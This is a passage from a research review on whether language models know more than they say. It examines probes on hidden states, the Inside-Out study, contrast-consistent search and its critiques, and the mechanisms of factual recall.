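The probe improves on greedy decoding by 2.5 points on average, and by another 8.3 points if somebody supplies the missing answer. Nobody could use the second improvement, because supplying the answer requires knowing it. The samples contain a correct answer for 44.3% of the questions, but the probe picks it for only about half of those questions. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that many of the correct answers it misses are lucky guesses, so nothing in the model favors them over the wrong answers.

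Gemma has the largest gap in K but gains the least from the probe, only one point. This can happen because K is based on all pairs of right and wrong answers, while the choice depends only on which answer ranks first. If two wrong answers out of 200 rank above the only right one, K is 0.99 but the choice is still wrong. The table also has no row for P(True), so it doesn't show whether the probe chooses better than the best external method.

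### Is the comparison fair to the model's outputs?

The probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions about the four relations in the test, while the external methods used the model as it was. Gekhman and colleagues removed any test questions from the training set. For relations such as marriage, where subject and object are both people, they also made sure that nobody was the subject of a question in one set and the answer to a question in the other. So the probe can't have learned from its training who is married to whom in the test questions. But it may have learned what right answers for each relation tend to look like, such as the kinds of names record labels have.

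They reply to doubts about the probe that they only wanted to show that hidden knowledge exists, and that a single internal method is enough for this. This is a good answer to the complaint that they didn't look for the best possible probe, but it doesn't show how much of the gap would remain if the external methods had also learned from labelled examples.

Later results suggest that the gap can be small when the external side is stronger. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined several output-side signals into one baseline for predicting whether a response is wrong, then added hidden states. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states raised the AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, the AUROC rose by less than 0.005, but the baseline was already close to perfect. These figures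 measure error detection across questions, so they don't translate directly into K.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked small models whether a conclusion follows from a list of premises. Qwen3 0.6B answered "YES" in all 1,200 cases and was wrong in half of them. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, but the difference between the model's output scores for "YES" and "NO" also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.887. That difference tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid, though "YES" always scored higher than "NO". Villuri and colleagues raised accuracy from 50% to 81% by moving the cutoff between the two answers, without using the hidden states. For the 8B model, the probe's lead over the output scores was only 0.008.

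Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in the output probabilities. Their explanation doesn't apply to *Inside-Out*, though, because K depends only on how the candidates are ranked, so a badly placed cutoff can't affect it. P(True) in *Inside-Out* compares only the scores of two letters, "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect, so it ranks answers exactly as the difference between those scores would. The external scores in *Inside-Out* therefore already included the kind that almost closed the gap for Villuri and colleagues, but they still did much worse than the probe. The results may differ because checking a conclusion against premises in the prompt is a different task from remembering who wrote a book.

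### Three methods in place of all of them

Researchers cannot prove that a model has hidden knowledge, because the definition refers to every external method and they can only test some. Gekhman and colleagues tested the two main kinds, which measure how readily a model produces an answer and how readily it accepts one. They also asked the models to state their confidence as a number, but this worked poorly. Testing more external methods could only narrow the gap or leave it unchanged.

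P(True) has stronger versions than the one in *Inside-Out*. Kadavath and colleagues had improved it by adding solved examples and a list of the model's own answers to the prompt, and *Inside-Out* used neither. It is hard to predict how much either would have helped. When Villuri and colleagues added four solved examples, the smallest model's cutoff moved to almost exactly the right place, but the model's AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893.

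The size of the gap also depends on the external method. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) used fifty questions to compute the average difference between hidden states for right and wrong answers, then scored new answers by how far they lay in that direction. On science and general-knowledge tests, this beat ranking by answer probability by up to 32 percentage points. The lead might shrink against a stronger external method, since answer probability did worse than P(True) for every model and relation in *Inside-Out*.

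One such method would let the model compare several candidates, whereas P(True) presents one answer at a time. Listing 200 candidates in one prompt would be difficult, but the model could compare two at a time. Without such a test, we don't know how much of the 40% gap would remain.

The definition also has a loophole. A model calculates its token scores by multiplying the last layer's hidden state by a matrix with one row per token. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and the hidden state has only a few thousand numbers, so we can normally solve for the hidden state if we have all the scores. The output probabilities determine the scores up to a constant, which is enough to solve for it. We could therefore rewrite a linear probe on the last layer as a function of the output probabilities, and it would count as external. To say that knowledge in the last layer is hidden, we would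 first have to limit how complicated an external method may be, or restrict whether it may be trained.

Whether an answer counts as hidden also depends on whether we compare the probe with the model's output probabilities or only with its chosen answer. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* reports that correct answers often appear among a model's high-probability candidates when it answers wrongly or says it is unsure. The model doesn't give these answers, but they are not hidden in the sense of *Inside-Out*, because anyone who can see the probabilities can find them.

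### Could the supplied answer give itself away?

In the most striking cases, the model never generated the right answer, so Gekhman and colleagues had to take it from the dataset. The wording of that answer might then set it apart from the answers the model generated, as "Volvo Buses" differs from "Volvo".

The probe could have learned such differences. Gekhman and colleagues kept a training question only if the model's greedy answer exactly matched the dataset's answer, so every right answer in the training set followed the dataset's naming style. They sampled the wrong answers at a temperature of 2, which tends to produce stranger text.

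Other parts of the design make this explanation less likely. The right answers in training came from greedy decoding, and the wrong ones came from sampling at a high temperature. A probe that had learned to prefer probable answers would therefore have ranked the supplied answers near the bottom. Gekhman and colleagues also formatted each supplied answer as if the model had just generated it. Ranking by answer probability never produced more perfect rankings after they supplied the missing answer, and in seven of the 12 combinations it produced fewer. So the model did not simply assign the supplied answers a high probability, but the probe could still have favoured the dataset's style.

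We could test this by supplying wrong answers from the same dataset, such as someone else's real spouse. If the probe also ranked many of these first, it would be responding to their style. If it ranked them first only about as often as expected by chance, the result would be much more convincing.

### Recognition without recall

Even if the right answer has no distinctive style, the probe shows only that the model responds differently to that answer once it is in the text. We might call this recognition, but people can also pick out an answer they never learned if it fits the question better than the others. Likewise, a model might prefer one author to another because the name suits the language and period of the book.

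Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that a model can detect that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. They partly address this problem by arguing that ranking every candidate answer to a question correctly is much more likely to reflect knowledge of the fact, particularly when the model itself generated the wrong candidates. In their view, the model knows the answer but fails to generate it, which they compare to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

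Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, tested recall and recognition of words. They gave six models of 7 to 72 billion parameters a definition and asked for the word. In English, between 15% and 29% of the words, depending on the model, did not appear in any of 21 attempts. When the models then had to choose from four options, they recognised about 11 words for every one they failed to recognise.

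They also checked how often a model could succeed just by picking the word that best fits the definition. They replaced the right word with a wrong one that matched the definition as closely as possible, and the models picked this decoy in 28% to 41% of cases. When the right word was restored, the models chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy. So a fair amount of apparent recognition can come from fit alone, although most of it seems to depend on the right word being present. *Inside-Out* has no such decoys, but it has far more wrong candidates per question.

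Xia and colleagues put more weight on a test without answer options, in which they gave the model the first letter of the word it had failed to give. In English, this raised its success rate by 50 percentage points compared with 20 further attempts without the letter, while a wrong letter lowered it. For instance, Qwen2.5 72B answered "isolationism" 21 times when the right word was "unilateralism". With the hint that the word begins with "u", it gave the right word in all 20 samples.

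The result shows that these models have many of the words they fail to give, which is not surprising for a common word like "unilateralism". It is less clear whether they connect the word with its definition before they get the hint. Xia and colleagues say that their controls can't separate recalling a word from searching for any word that fits both the definition and the letter. The models' failures are also less extreme than those in *Inside-Out*, since 20 failed samples only show that the chance of success is probably below 14%. In another 20 attempts without a hint, the models produced about 11% of the missing English words.

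In tests with factual questions, Sok and colleagues separately examined errors where the right first token was outside the most probable 95% of the distribution. These made up 59% of Llama 3.1 70B's errors. Supplying the right first token corrected 45% of them, while trying all the model's own likely first tokens found a correct answer in only 23%. In 65% of cases, the model was also more confident after the right first token than after a comparable wrong one. That confidence is an external signal, but not one of the three that *Inside-Out* compared with its probe.

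Large gaps between recognition and recall appear in other factual tasks too. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) asked GPT-4o who wrote each of 9,108 academic papers. For papers with at most two citations, it recalled almost none of the author lists but picked the right one from four lists of equal length far more often than chance. Its accuracy fell in one of two stricter versions of the test but stayed far above chance. The paper attributes most of the recall errors to failed retrieval. However, GPT-4o could also have made some of the correct choices by matching a paper's topic to a group of researchers, even if the wrong lists came from the same broad field.

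*The Future of Facts* (2026) suggests that the gap depends on how much exposure a model has had to a fact. In experiments with invented facts, models could verify more than they could generate, but only within a certain range of exposure to the data. The paper also mentions an earlier study that found no such gap for Qwen-2 on a set of real questions. A model may therefore learn to recognise an answer before it learns to produce it. If so, the cases in *Inside-Out* may be facts that the model has partly learned, and "perfectly known" would be too strong a description.

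Calderon and colleagues compare their multiple-choice results to the "feeling of knowing", in which people correctly predict that they will recognise an answer they can't recall. A student who could only pick the right name from a list would fail the question in an oral exam, but we would still say the student had learned something about it.

### Larger and newer models

Gekhman and colleagues did not test models above nine billion parameters because they had to generate, mark and score a thousand answers for every question. Later evidence on larger models is mixed, partly because the studies compare hidden states with different things.

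*Revealing economic facts* (2025) covers models with up to 70 billion parameters, including one that thinks before answering. A linear model trained on their hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the models' written answers did, especially for less common statistics. The paper compares these estimates with written answers, not output probabilities, so it doesn't establish hidden knowledge in the strict sense. Training the linear model could also have helped by correcting a consistent error, such as written estimates that were always too high.

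*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) compares the answer that can be read from a model's hidden states with the option the model chooses. The gap between the two generally shrank as models grew, but it remained in Qwen3 32B. Villuri and colleagues also found a shrinking gap as models grew from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using a different task and a stricter comparison.

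None of these studies repeats the central experiment of *Inside-Out*, with a thousand samples per question and a probe that ranks all the candidates, so we don't know whether the 7.2% figure would rise or fall in a larger model. A larger model might generate more of the answers that the probe ranks highest, which would lower the figure, or it might store more rare facts that it can't produce, which would raise it. Outside researchers can't run this test on models such as GPT-5 because it requires access to their hidden states.

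## Does a probe detect knowledge or something that goes along with it?

A probe can use any difference between hidden states labelled right and those labelled wrong. If a model tends to be right about famous people, a probe that only detects fame will predict correctness quite well, but it won't show whether the model knows a particular fact. Gekhman and colleagues avoided some of these problems in *Inside-Out* by comparing answers to the same question. Many other claims that models know more than they say rest on probes without that safeguard.

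### Reading truth from hidden states

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) gave two models simple statements, half of them true, about topics such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network to recognise the true statements from the models' hidden states, then tested it on a topic left out of its training. Average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model. The models only read statements that the researchers had prepared, so they were not lying in this test, despite the paper's title.

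Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find the same kind of signal without telling the probe which statements are true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No". It normalises the hidden states of the two groups separately, so that the probe can't just detect the last word. The probe gives each text a probability p of being true, and training minimises the average of

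[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The probe's loss has two terms. The first is zero when the probabilities it gives the two answers add up to 1, as they should if exactly one answer is right. The second keeps the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Across six models and ten datasets, the probe beat the models' own answers by 4% on average. But a probe that gets every question backwards has the same loss as one that gets every question right, so someone still has to decide which end of the scale means "true".

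Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on labelled examples and improved error detection by reading the hidden states at the exact tokens of the answer. But their probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall. A probe for truth in general should work on any task, so either models represent several kinds of correctness separately, or the probes learned cues that differ from task to task.

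### Early objections

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested the methods of Azaria and Mitchell and of Burns and colleagues on simple negations. Probes trained on plain statements did badly on the same statements with "not" added. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France" use almost the same words, so a probe that responds to how well the words go together will tend to classify both as true.

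They also objected to finding truth through consistency. If most people believe a statement, they don't believe its negation, so "most people believe this" passes the consistency test just as "this is true" does. Representing what people believe would help a model predict the human writing it is trained on.

*Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general version of this point. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, and let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the probe outputs p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the second is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. A probe can therefore achieve a perfect loss by detecting only whether the question mentions an animal.

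In practice, a probe can detect something other than knowledge. When Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each question, the probe often learned to detect which word they had added. When they inserted a character's opinion about a film review, the probe often tracked that opinion instead of the reviewer's.

Labels solve this problem, because a probe trained on labelled examples can't do well by detecting a random word. They don't stop the probe from detecting a property that does go along with correctness, and later researchers have proposed several.

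### Recall without truth

A model may use the same process to recall a fact and to make certain errors. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of Barack Obama and Chicago, which often occur together in text. This association helps a model complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" correctly, but it can also lead the model to say that Obama was born in Chicago. If a probe detects only that the model used a strong association, it will give a positive result for both answers.

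To separate such errors from others, Cheang and colleagues interfered with attention, the mechanism by which a model's computation at one token uses information from earlier tokens. They turned 12,293 Wikidata triples into unfinished sentences and recorded each model's greedy answer and its probabilities for the next token. Then they ran the sentence again while blocking attention to the subject's name. If the answer depended on the name, the probabilities should change a lot. They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

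JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), with M = (P + Q)/2

P and Q are the probabilities before and after the block, and the sums run over all tokens. The divergence is 0 if nothing changes and grows as the distributions become more different. An error counts as "associated" if its divergence exceeds the average for correct answers, and as "unassociated" otherwise. For example, if a model completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland" and would give much the same answer without seeing her name, the error is unassociated.

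They then tested how well different detectors separate correct answers from each type of error. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen error. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Llama 3 8B, associated errors | Llama 3 8B, unassociated errors | Mistral 7B, associated errors | Mistral 7B, unassociated errors |
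|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Every method detected unassociated errors well and associated errors badly. A subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, detected Llama's unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes did, without any access to the model. A probe's high overall score may therefore mostly reflect how many obscure subjects the test contains.

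Part of this result is unavoidable, because the sorting rule picks out errors that resemble correct answers in one internal respect, and the test is whether internal signals can tell those errors from correct answers. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention, and point out that altering the hidden states of the subject and of the last token showed the same similarity. But those hidden states also depend on attention to the subject, so the check is not entirely independent.

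The conclusion that hidden states reflect recall and not truth also goes slightly too far. The best probe reached 0.69 at separating Llama's associated errors from correct answers, while the answer's probability was useless for this, so the hidden state carries at least a weak signal. That signal could be information about the fact itself. If the two groups contain different mixes of questions, though, the probe could have learned which relations produce more of these errors.

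Fine-tuning produced a similar result without a probe. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions on which it had made unassociated errors. It then declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of questions with associated errors, which is close to the 29.5% rate for questions it had answered correctly.

Only 16% of Llama's errors were associated. The share was about 29% for the most popular group of subjects and about 1% for the least popular, so ordinary users, who mostly ask about well-known things, will see more of these errors than a test of obscure facts suggests. "Belmopan" looks like an associated error. The question about Toledo District doesn't mention Belize, so the model probably had to use the district's name to get to the Belizean capital. A probe that detects recall could easily classify that answer as correct.

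### Easy and hard questions

A probe may instead detect how hard a question is. Most models will know the capital of France and few will know the capital of Toledo District, so a probe can predict a model's success fairly well without learning anything specific to that model.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this by training probes to predict one model's correctness from another model's hidden states. For example, to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B would answer a question correctly, they ran the question through Gemma 2 9B and trained a probe on Gemma's hidden states, with Llama's results as labels. Gemma has no access to Llama, so anything this probe detects can be detected without Llama's hidden states. They compared it with a probe on Llama's own hidden states, using three models and three sets of factual questions. The table shows the AUROC of the probe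 on a model's own states minus that of the best probe on another model's states.

| Model whose success the probes predict | All questions | Questions on which the models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.017 to 0.021 | 0.023 to 0.034 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.012 to 0.002 | 0.018 to 0.032 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.010 to −0.005 | 0.015 to 0.016 |

On the full sets, only Gemma's own states had an advantage. But they were also particularly good at predicting the other models' success, which suggests that they represent questions well in general, not that Gemma has special access to itself.

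On about 80% of factual questions, the models are either both right or both wrong. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this overlap was masking a real difference, because a sign that Gemma will succeed is usually also a sign that Llama will. They therefore kept the same probes but looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own hidden states did better than the other model's in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The lead was close to zero in the early layers and grew in the deeper ones, as we would expect if it came from the model's attempt to recall the answer. There was no such advantage on mathematics problems, perhaps because their difficulty depends more on the problem than on what a particular model has memorised.

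Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%, by which they mean the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score:

(own − outside) / (1 − outside)

We can use this formula to recover the scores. On one dataset, Gemma's lead is 0.034 and closes 6.8% of the distance, so the outside probe must have scored about 0.50 and Gemma's own about 0.53. Across the nine combinations, the probes on a model's own states score roughly 0.50 to 0.57 where the models disagree, compared with about 0.75 to 0.80 on all questions. These are averages over layers, and the best layers have a lead of up to 0.081. Still, probes on another model could predict most of what these probes could.

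The comparison also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. Suppose Gemma's hidden states contain a private sign that Gemma will succeed. A probe trained to predict Llama's success from those states, over all questions, learns to treat this sign as evidence that Llama will succeed. When one model succeeds and the other fails, the sign leads the probe to the wrong prediction, so Llama's own probe could do better even if it detected nothing private to Llama. Since the advantage appears for all three models, some of them probably have private information about their recall, but an advantage for one model doesn't prove that this model has it.

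Many test sets combine easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training data ends, so a probe can predict errors from a recent year in the question. To break the link between recent years and errors, Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, added obscure questions about earlier events, such as who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. The paper's baselines used the question's words, length, subject area and expected difficulty, along with any year it mentioned.

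On Qwen3 1.7B, a probe on the hidden state just before the answer predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points better than the strongest baseline. It did 3.0 points better than the baseline on questions about earlier events and 2.5 points worse within the obscure ones. All three differences are within the variation between parts of the data. The lead was larger, at 7.4 points, when the same hidden states were used to predict whether the model would refuse to answer or give a wrong answer. That makes sense, because a model has to compute the decision to refuse, but it can answer without computing whether the answer is true.

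The result doesn't hold for every small model. On PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying popularity, the lead for correctness was 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 4.4 for Qwen3 1.7B. It was only 5.8 points for Qwen3 4B, which is larger than the Llama model. Kazei suggests that training explains the difference, since Meta trained the Llama 3 models to decline questions they would answer confidently but wrongly, and the published reports on Qwen3 describe nothing similar. If so, the probe may be detecting a signal that training strengthened. Because the baselines used only the question, even a lead of 25 points doesn't show that the information is missing from the model's output probabilities.

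Question difficulty can't explain why a probe ranks one answer above another to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares attempts both across questions and within the same question, using hidden states from early in a model's reasoning, before it has stated an answer. Across questions, the hidden states added little to a baseline that included difficulty. But they still separated correct from incorrect attempts at the same question. This supports *Inside-Out*'s choice to compare answers to the same question.

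### What the answer itself gives away

Comparing answers to the same question controls for its difficulty, but the answers can still differ in ways other than correctness. In part of their study, Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusion of an argument and then predicted whether it was correct. Ten simple features of the text, such as length, format and completeness, predicted this at least as well as probes of the hidden states. For a four-billion-parameter model, the features had an AUROC of 0.947 on new kinds of argument, compared with 0.818 for the probes. The models mostly failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which a reader could recognise from the text alone.

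How answers are marked can also create an apparent internal signal. When Villuri and colleagues marked conclusions by matching keywords, 15.7% counted as correct, but two stronger models acting as judges accepted only 5.5%. Keyword matching partly measures wording, so a probe can score well by learning to predict which conclusions will match. Testing the probe on new arguments doesn't reveal the problem, because those are marked by the same faulty rule.

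The test in which small models judged whether a conclusion follows from given premises was more tightly controlled, but a probe could still predict many of the answers without the premises. The probe on Qwen3 0.6B scored 0.962 with the right premises. When Villuri and colleagues trained a probe on the conclusion alone, it scored 0.817, although nobody can judge whether a conclusion follows from premises they haven't seen. With the premises of a different argument, the score was 0.828. Much of the signal therefore came from how plausible the conclusion sounded.

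How much the probe's score depends on the premises varies with the type of wrong conclusion. When the researchers made a conclusion wrong by negating it, the probe scored 0.933 without any premises. When they only swapped the roles, changing "the teacher thanked the student" to "the student thanked the teacher", it scored 0.592 without premises and 0.915 with them. Most of the signal for swapped roles must depend on the premises, because both versions sound about equally plausible.

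Researchers also designed a task in which right and wrong answers look alike. The model reads how an ant moves on a grid, for instance three units left and then two units up, and judges whether a proposed final position is right. Every wrong position is the correct end point of another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone doesn't reveal whether it is right. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500, which is chance.

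Qwen3 0.6B again said "YES" every time. On paths of four to six moves, its output scores had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe had one of 0.581, both only slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance. On paths of two or three moves, the output scores reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. This is good evidence that a probe can find information that the output mostly loses, since neither the wording of the candidate nor a badly placed cutoff can explain the gap. But a probe with an AUROC of 0.704 is still far from reliable, and the model had to work out the position from the prompt, so the result is only weak evidence about stored facts.

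A probe can pass such tests and still detect something that the output also shows. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026), controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed 60.3% of the probes' signal on average across 14 models. Methods that used only the output could not recover the rest. In the database task of *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, the identifier an answer concerned was enough on its own to predict Qwen's errors with an AUROC of 0.983, so a similar score from a probe on that task would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

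In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong and colleagues reported that their method beat answer probabilities by 32 points. This lead is also hard to interpret, because their method learned from fifty labelled examples and the answer probabilities used none.

### Statements that are too easy to tell apart

Many probe studies use statements that researchers wrote for the purpose. A researcher can create false statements from a table of cities and countries by putting cities in the wrong country. One dataset contains the false statement that Dharān is in Ecuador. A person who has never heard of Dharān might reject this just because the name doesn't look Spanish. Models are more likely to make subtler errors, such as naming the wrong town in the right country.

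Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, therefore built harder tests. They sampled plausible false statements from tables, and turned questions and answers into true and false statements that depend on what the tested model itself generates. With two open models, they confirmed the earlier findings only in part, and the probes had trouble generalising to the statements based on the models' own output. This is a serious limitation, because a hallucination detector would have to check such statements.

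A probe that rejects the claim that Dharān is in Ecuador may be relying on knowledge of what Ecuadorian place names look like. To show that the model knows where Dharān is, the probe would also have to reject claims that put it in the wrong country when the name would fit there.

### When the model has no view

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) object that most probes must label every statement either true or false. In their example, a model that has never encountered Dharān may have no information for or against any statement about where it is, but the probe will still label each one true or false.

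They identify two further assumptions behind most probes. The first is that labels based on the real world also describe what the model has learned. If the training set labels a statement false and the model has no information about it, the probe has to learn the label from something else, such as unusual names. A score of 0.5 is also hard to interpret, since the model might be undecided or the probe might not work. The second assumption is that the last token contains the signal. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" can't be true or false until "Latvia" appears, but many probes give confident scores on "the", "city" and "of".

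Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested probes on statements about which a model has no information by inventing names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They did the same for medicines and word definitions, and tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They let the usual true-or-false probes abstain by adding conformal prediction, which turns scores into sets of possible labels. They counted the verdict as "neither" unless the set contained only "true" or only "false". The probes still often confidently classified invented statements as true or false, and they did worse on topics outside their training.

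Their own method trains separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither", looks at every token and combines the results. It did better overall and transferred better between topics. They conclude that models represent "neither" as a third status, and that truth and falsehood are not simply opposite ends of one line.

The evidence for the second conclusion is the finding that the direction for "true" was not the exact opposite of the direction for "false". This evidence is weaker than it seems, because each probe separates one group from both of the others, so the "neither" group affects both directions. Suppose true statements lie at (1, 0), false ones at (−1, 0) and "neither" ones at (0, 1). An arrow from the average of the other two groups is (1.5, −0.5) for "true" and (−1.5, −0.5) for "false". The cosine similarity of these arrows is −0.8, where exact opposites would have −1, even though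 true and false are symmetrical in this example.

The "neither" signal might also indicate strange words. "Staakess" and "Marbate" don't look like names from any particular language, and a model could represent that without representing that it lacks information about them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented statements need further validation. A harder test would use real towns that the model has never answered questions about correctly, although we would then have to rely on sampling to decide what it doesn't know.

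The problem of forced choices applies to rankings as well. If we use a probe to rank two hundred towns as the capital of a district that doesn't exist, one of them will still come first. In *Inside-Out*, the right answer came first far more often than it would by chance, so forced choice doesn't explain the overall result. But for any single question, we can't tell from the ranking alone whether the model had information about the fact or an answer came first only because one of them had to.

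### Controls for a claim of internal knowledge

Each of these explanations suggests a check, and different researchers have carried out different ones:

- Compare right and wrong answers to the same question, so that difficulty can't explain the result. Gekhman and colleagues did this in *Inside-Out*, and *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* includes the same comparison. When a probe reads only the question, another model's hidden states can serve as a baseline, as in the study by Ashuach and colleagues.
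- Test the probe on the answer without the question, or with a different question. Villuri and colleagues did both in their logic task, and the ant task passes the test by design.
- Give the output-based method the same labelled examples as the probe. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* combines several output signals in its baseline. *Inside-Out* trained only the probe.
- Report separately on errors that depend on a strong association with the subject, as Cheang and colleagues did.
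- Use wrong answers that the model itself produces, and check the labels. *Inside-Out* largely meets this condition, and Servedio and colleagues showed why it matters.
- Include questions or statements about which the model can have no information, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did.
- Test on negations and on topics outside the training data. Azaria and Mitchell already used new topics, but their probes failed on the negations that Levinstein and Herrmann tried.

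None of these studies meets every criterion on the list. The ant task comes closest on the first three, but it doesn't involve stored facts. *Inside-Out* does, and it trained its probe only on questions that the model had answered correctly, which reduces the mismatch between the labels and what the model has learned. The main gaps are the untrained output methods and the lack of a test with the question removed or changed. Even a probe that passed every check would show only that the model contains the information, and other experiments would be needed to find out whether the model uses it.

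The missing test would be easy to run. Suppose a probe ranks Punta Gorda above Belmopan and all other Belizean towns as the capital of Toledo District. We could keep the same list of towns and ask for the capital of Corozal District, which is Corozal Town. If Punta Gorda still ranked first, the probe would be responding to something about the name. If Corozal Town ranked first instead, and the other districts' capitals did the same when we asked for them, we would have much better evidence that the hidden states connect each district with its capital.

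## Why would a model not say an answer that can be read from its hidden states?

Even if a probe passes every check and shows that a model's hidden states connect Toledo District with Punta Gorda, the model may still answer "Belmopan". To explain this, we need to know how a model gets from a question to an answer.

### How a model recalls a fact

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied unfinished sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", which should continue with "Apple". They used two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. In these models, every layer updates a token's hidden state by addition:

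new state = old state + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP, a small neural network inside the layer, works on one token's state at a time.

Recall begins when MLPs in the early layers add information about Beats Music to the hidden state of the name's last token. Geva and colleagues used such states to rank the whole vocabulary, then checked how many of the top 50 tokens occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share rose to almost half in the later layers. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Switching off the early MLPs reduced the share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

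Attention then carries information about the relation, here ownership, to the last position, where the model will produce its answer. Slightly later, it also carries information there from the subject. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last position to the relation words, the probability of the answer fell by 35–45%. When they blocked attention to the subject instead, it fell by up to 60%. Cheang and colleagues later blocked attention to the subject to sort errors.

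In the upper layers, attention extracts the attribute that fits the relation. For 68.2% of GPT-2's sentences, the attention output of at least one layer ranked the final answer first. In the subject's hidden state, that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average. The subject's state therefore contains much more than the answer, and the model still has to select the right part.

Geva and colleagues examined only sentences that the models completed correctly, but their account suggests how a model could fail to give the answer. The hidden state for "Toledo District" might contain Punta Gorda among many other associations, and the later layers might select something else.

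*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) helps explain why the wrong answer is often of the right type. Attention consists of parallel units called heads, some of which respond to the relation but hardly at all to the subject. Such a head could raise the scores of capitals whenever the question is about a capital, regardless of the district. Preliminary results in the paper suggest that these heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

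### Reading an answer and writing it

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations*, ask whether the first token of the right answer can be decoded from the intermediate layers ("read") and whether the final layer ranks that token first ("write"). These two questions replace the broader question of what a model knows.

For the second question, they use the selection margin, which is the score of the right token minus the score of its strongest rival:

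m = z_a − z_b

Suppose the final layer gives "Punta" a score of 9 and "Bel", the start of "Belmopan", a score of 11. The margin is −2, so greedy decoding starts the wrong answer. At a temperature of 1, "Punta" is e⁻² ≈ 0.14 times as probable as "Bel", so sampling would still produce it fairly often. With a margin of −7, "Punta" would be about a thousandth as probable as "Bel" and could easily be absent from 1,000 samples.

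The margin can also be divided into a part that doesn't depend on the question and a part that does. If w_a and w_b are the weights that turn the final hidden state h into the two scores, and h̄ is the average final state over many questions, then

m = (w_a − w_b) · h̄ + (w_a − w_b) · (h − h̄)

In the example, "Bel" might lead "Punta" by 3 in the average state, and the question about Toledo District might shift the margin by 1 towards "Punta". The shift would be in the right direction but too small to overcome the model's general preference for "Bel", which would still lead by 2.

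Ruscio and Thompson tested eight models of one to eight billion parameters on 500 questions each from PopQA. They looked at the questions for which the model ranked a wrong token first, ignoring punctuation and special tokens. A failure counts as readable if, somewhere in the middle or later-middle layers, the right token reaches a higher score than any of a set of plausible wrong answers reaches in those layers. They obtained these scores with three readers:

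- The logit lens applies the model's own output step to an intermediate hidden state.
- The tuned reader first uses a linear regression to predict the final hidden state from the intermediate one.
- The trained probe learns from other questions to match hidden states with right answers.

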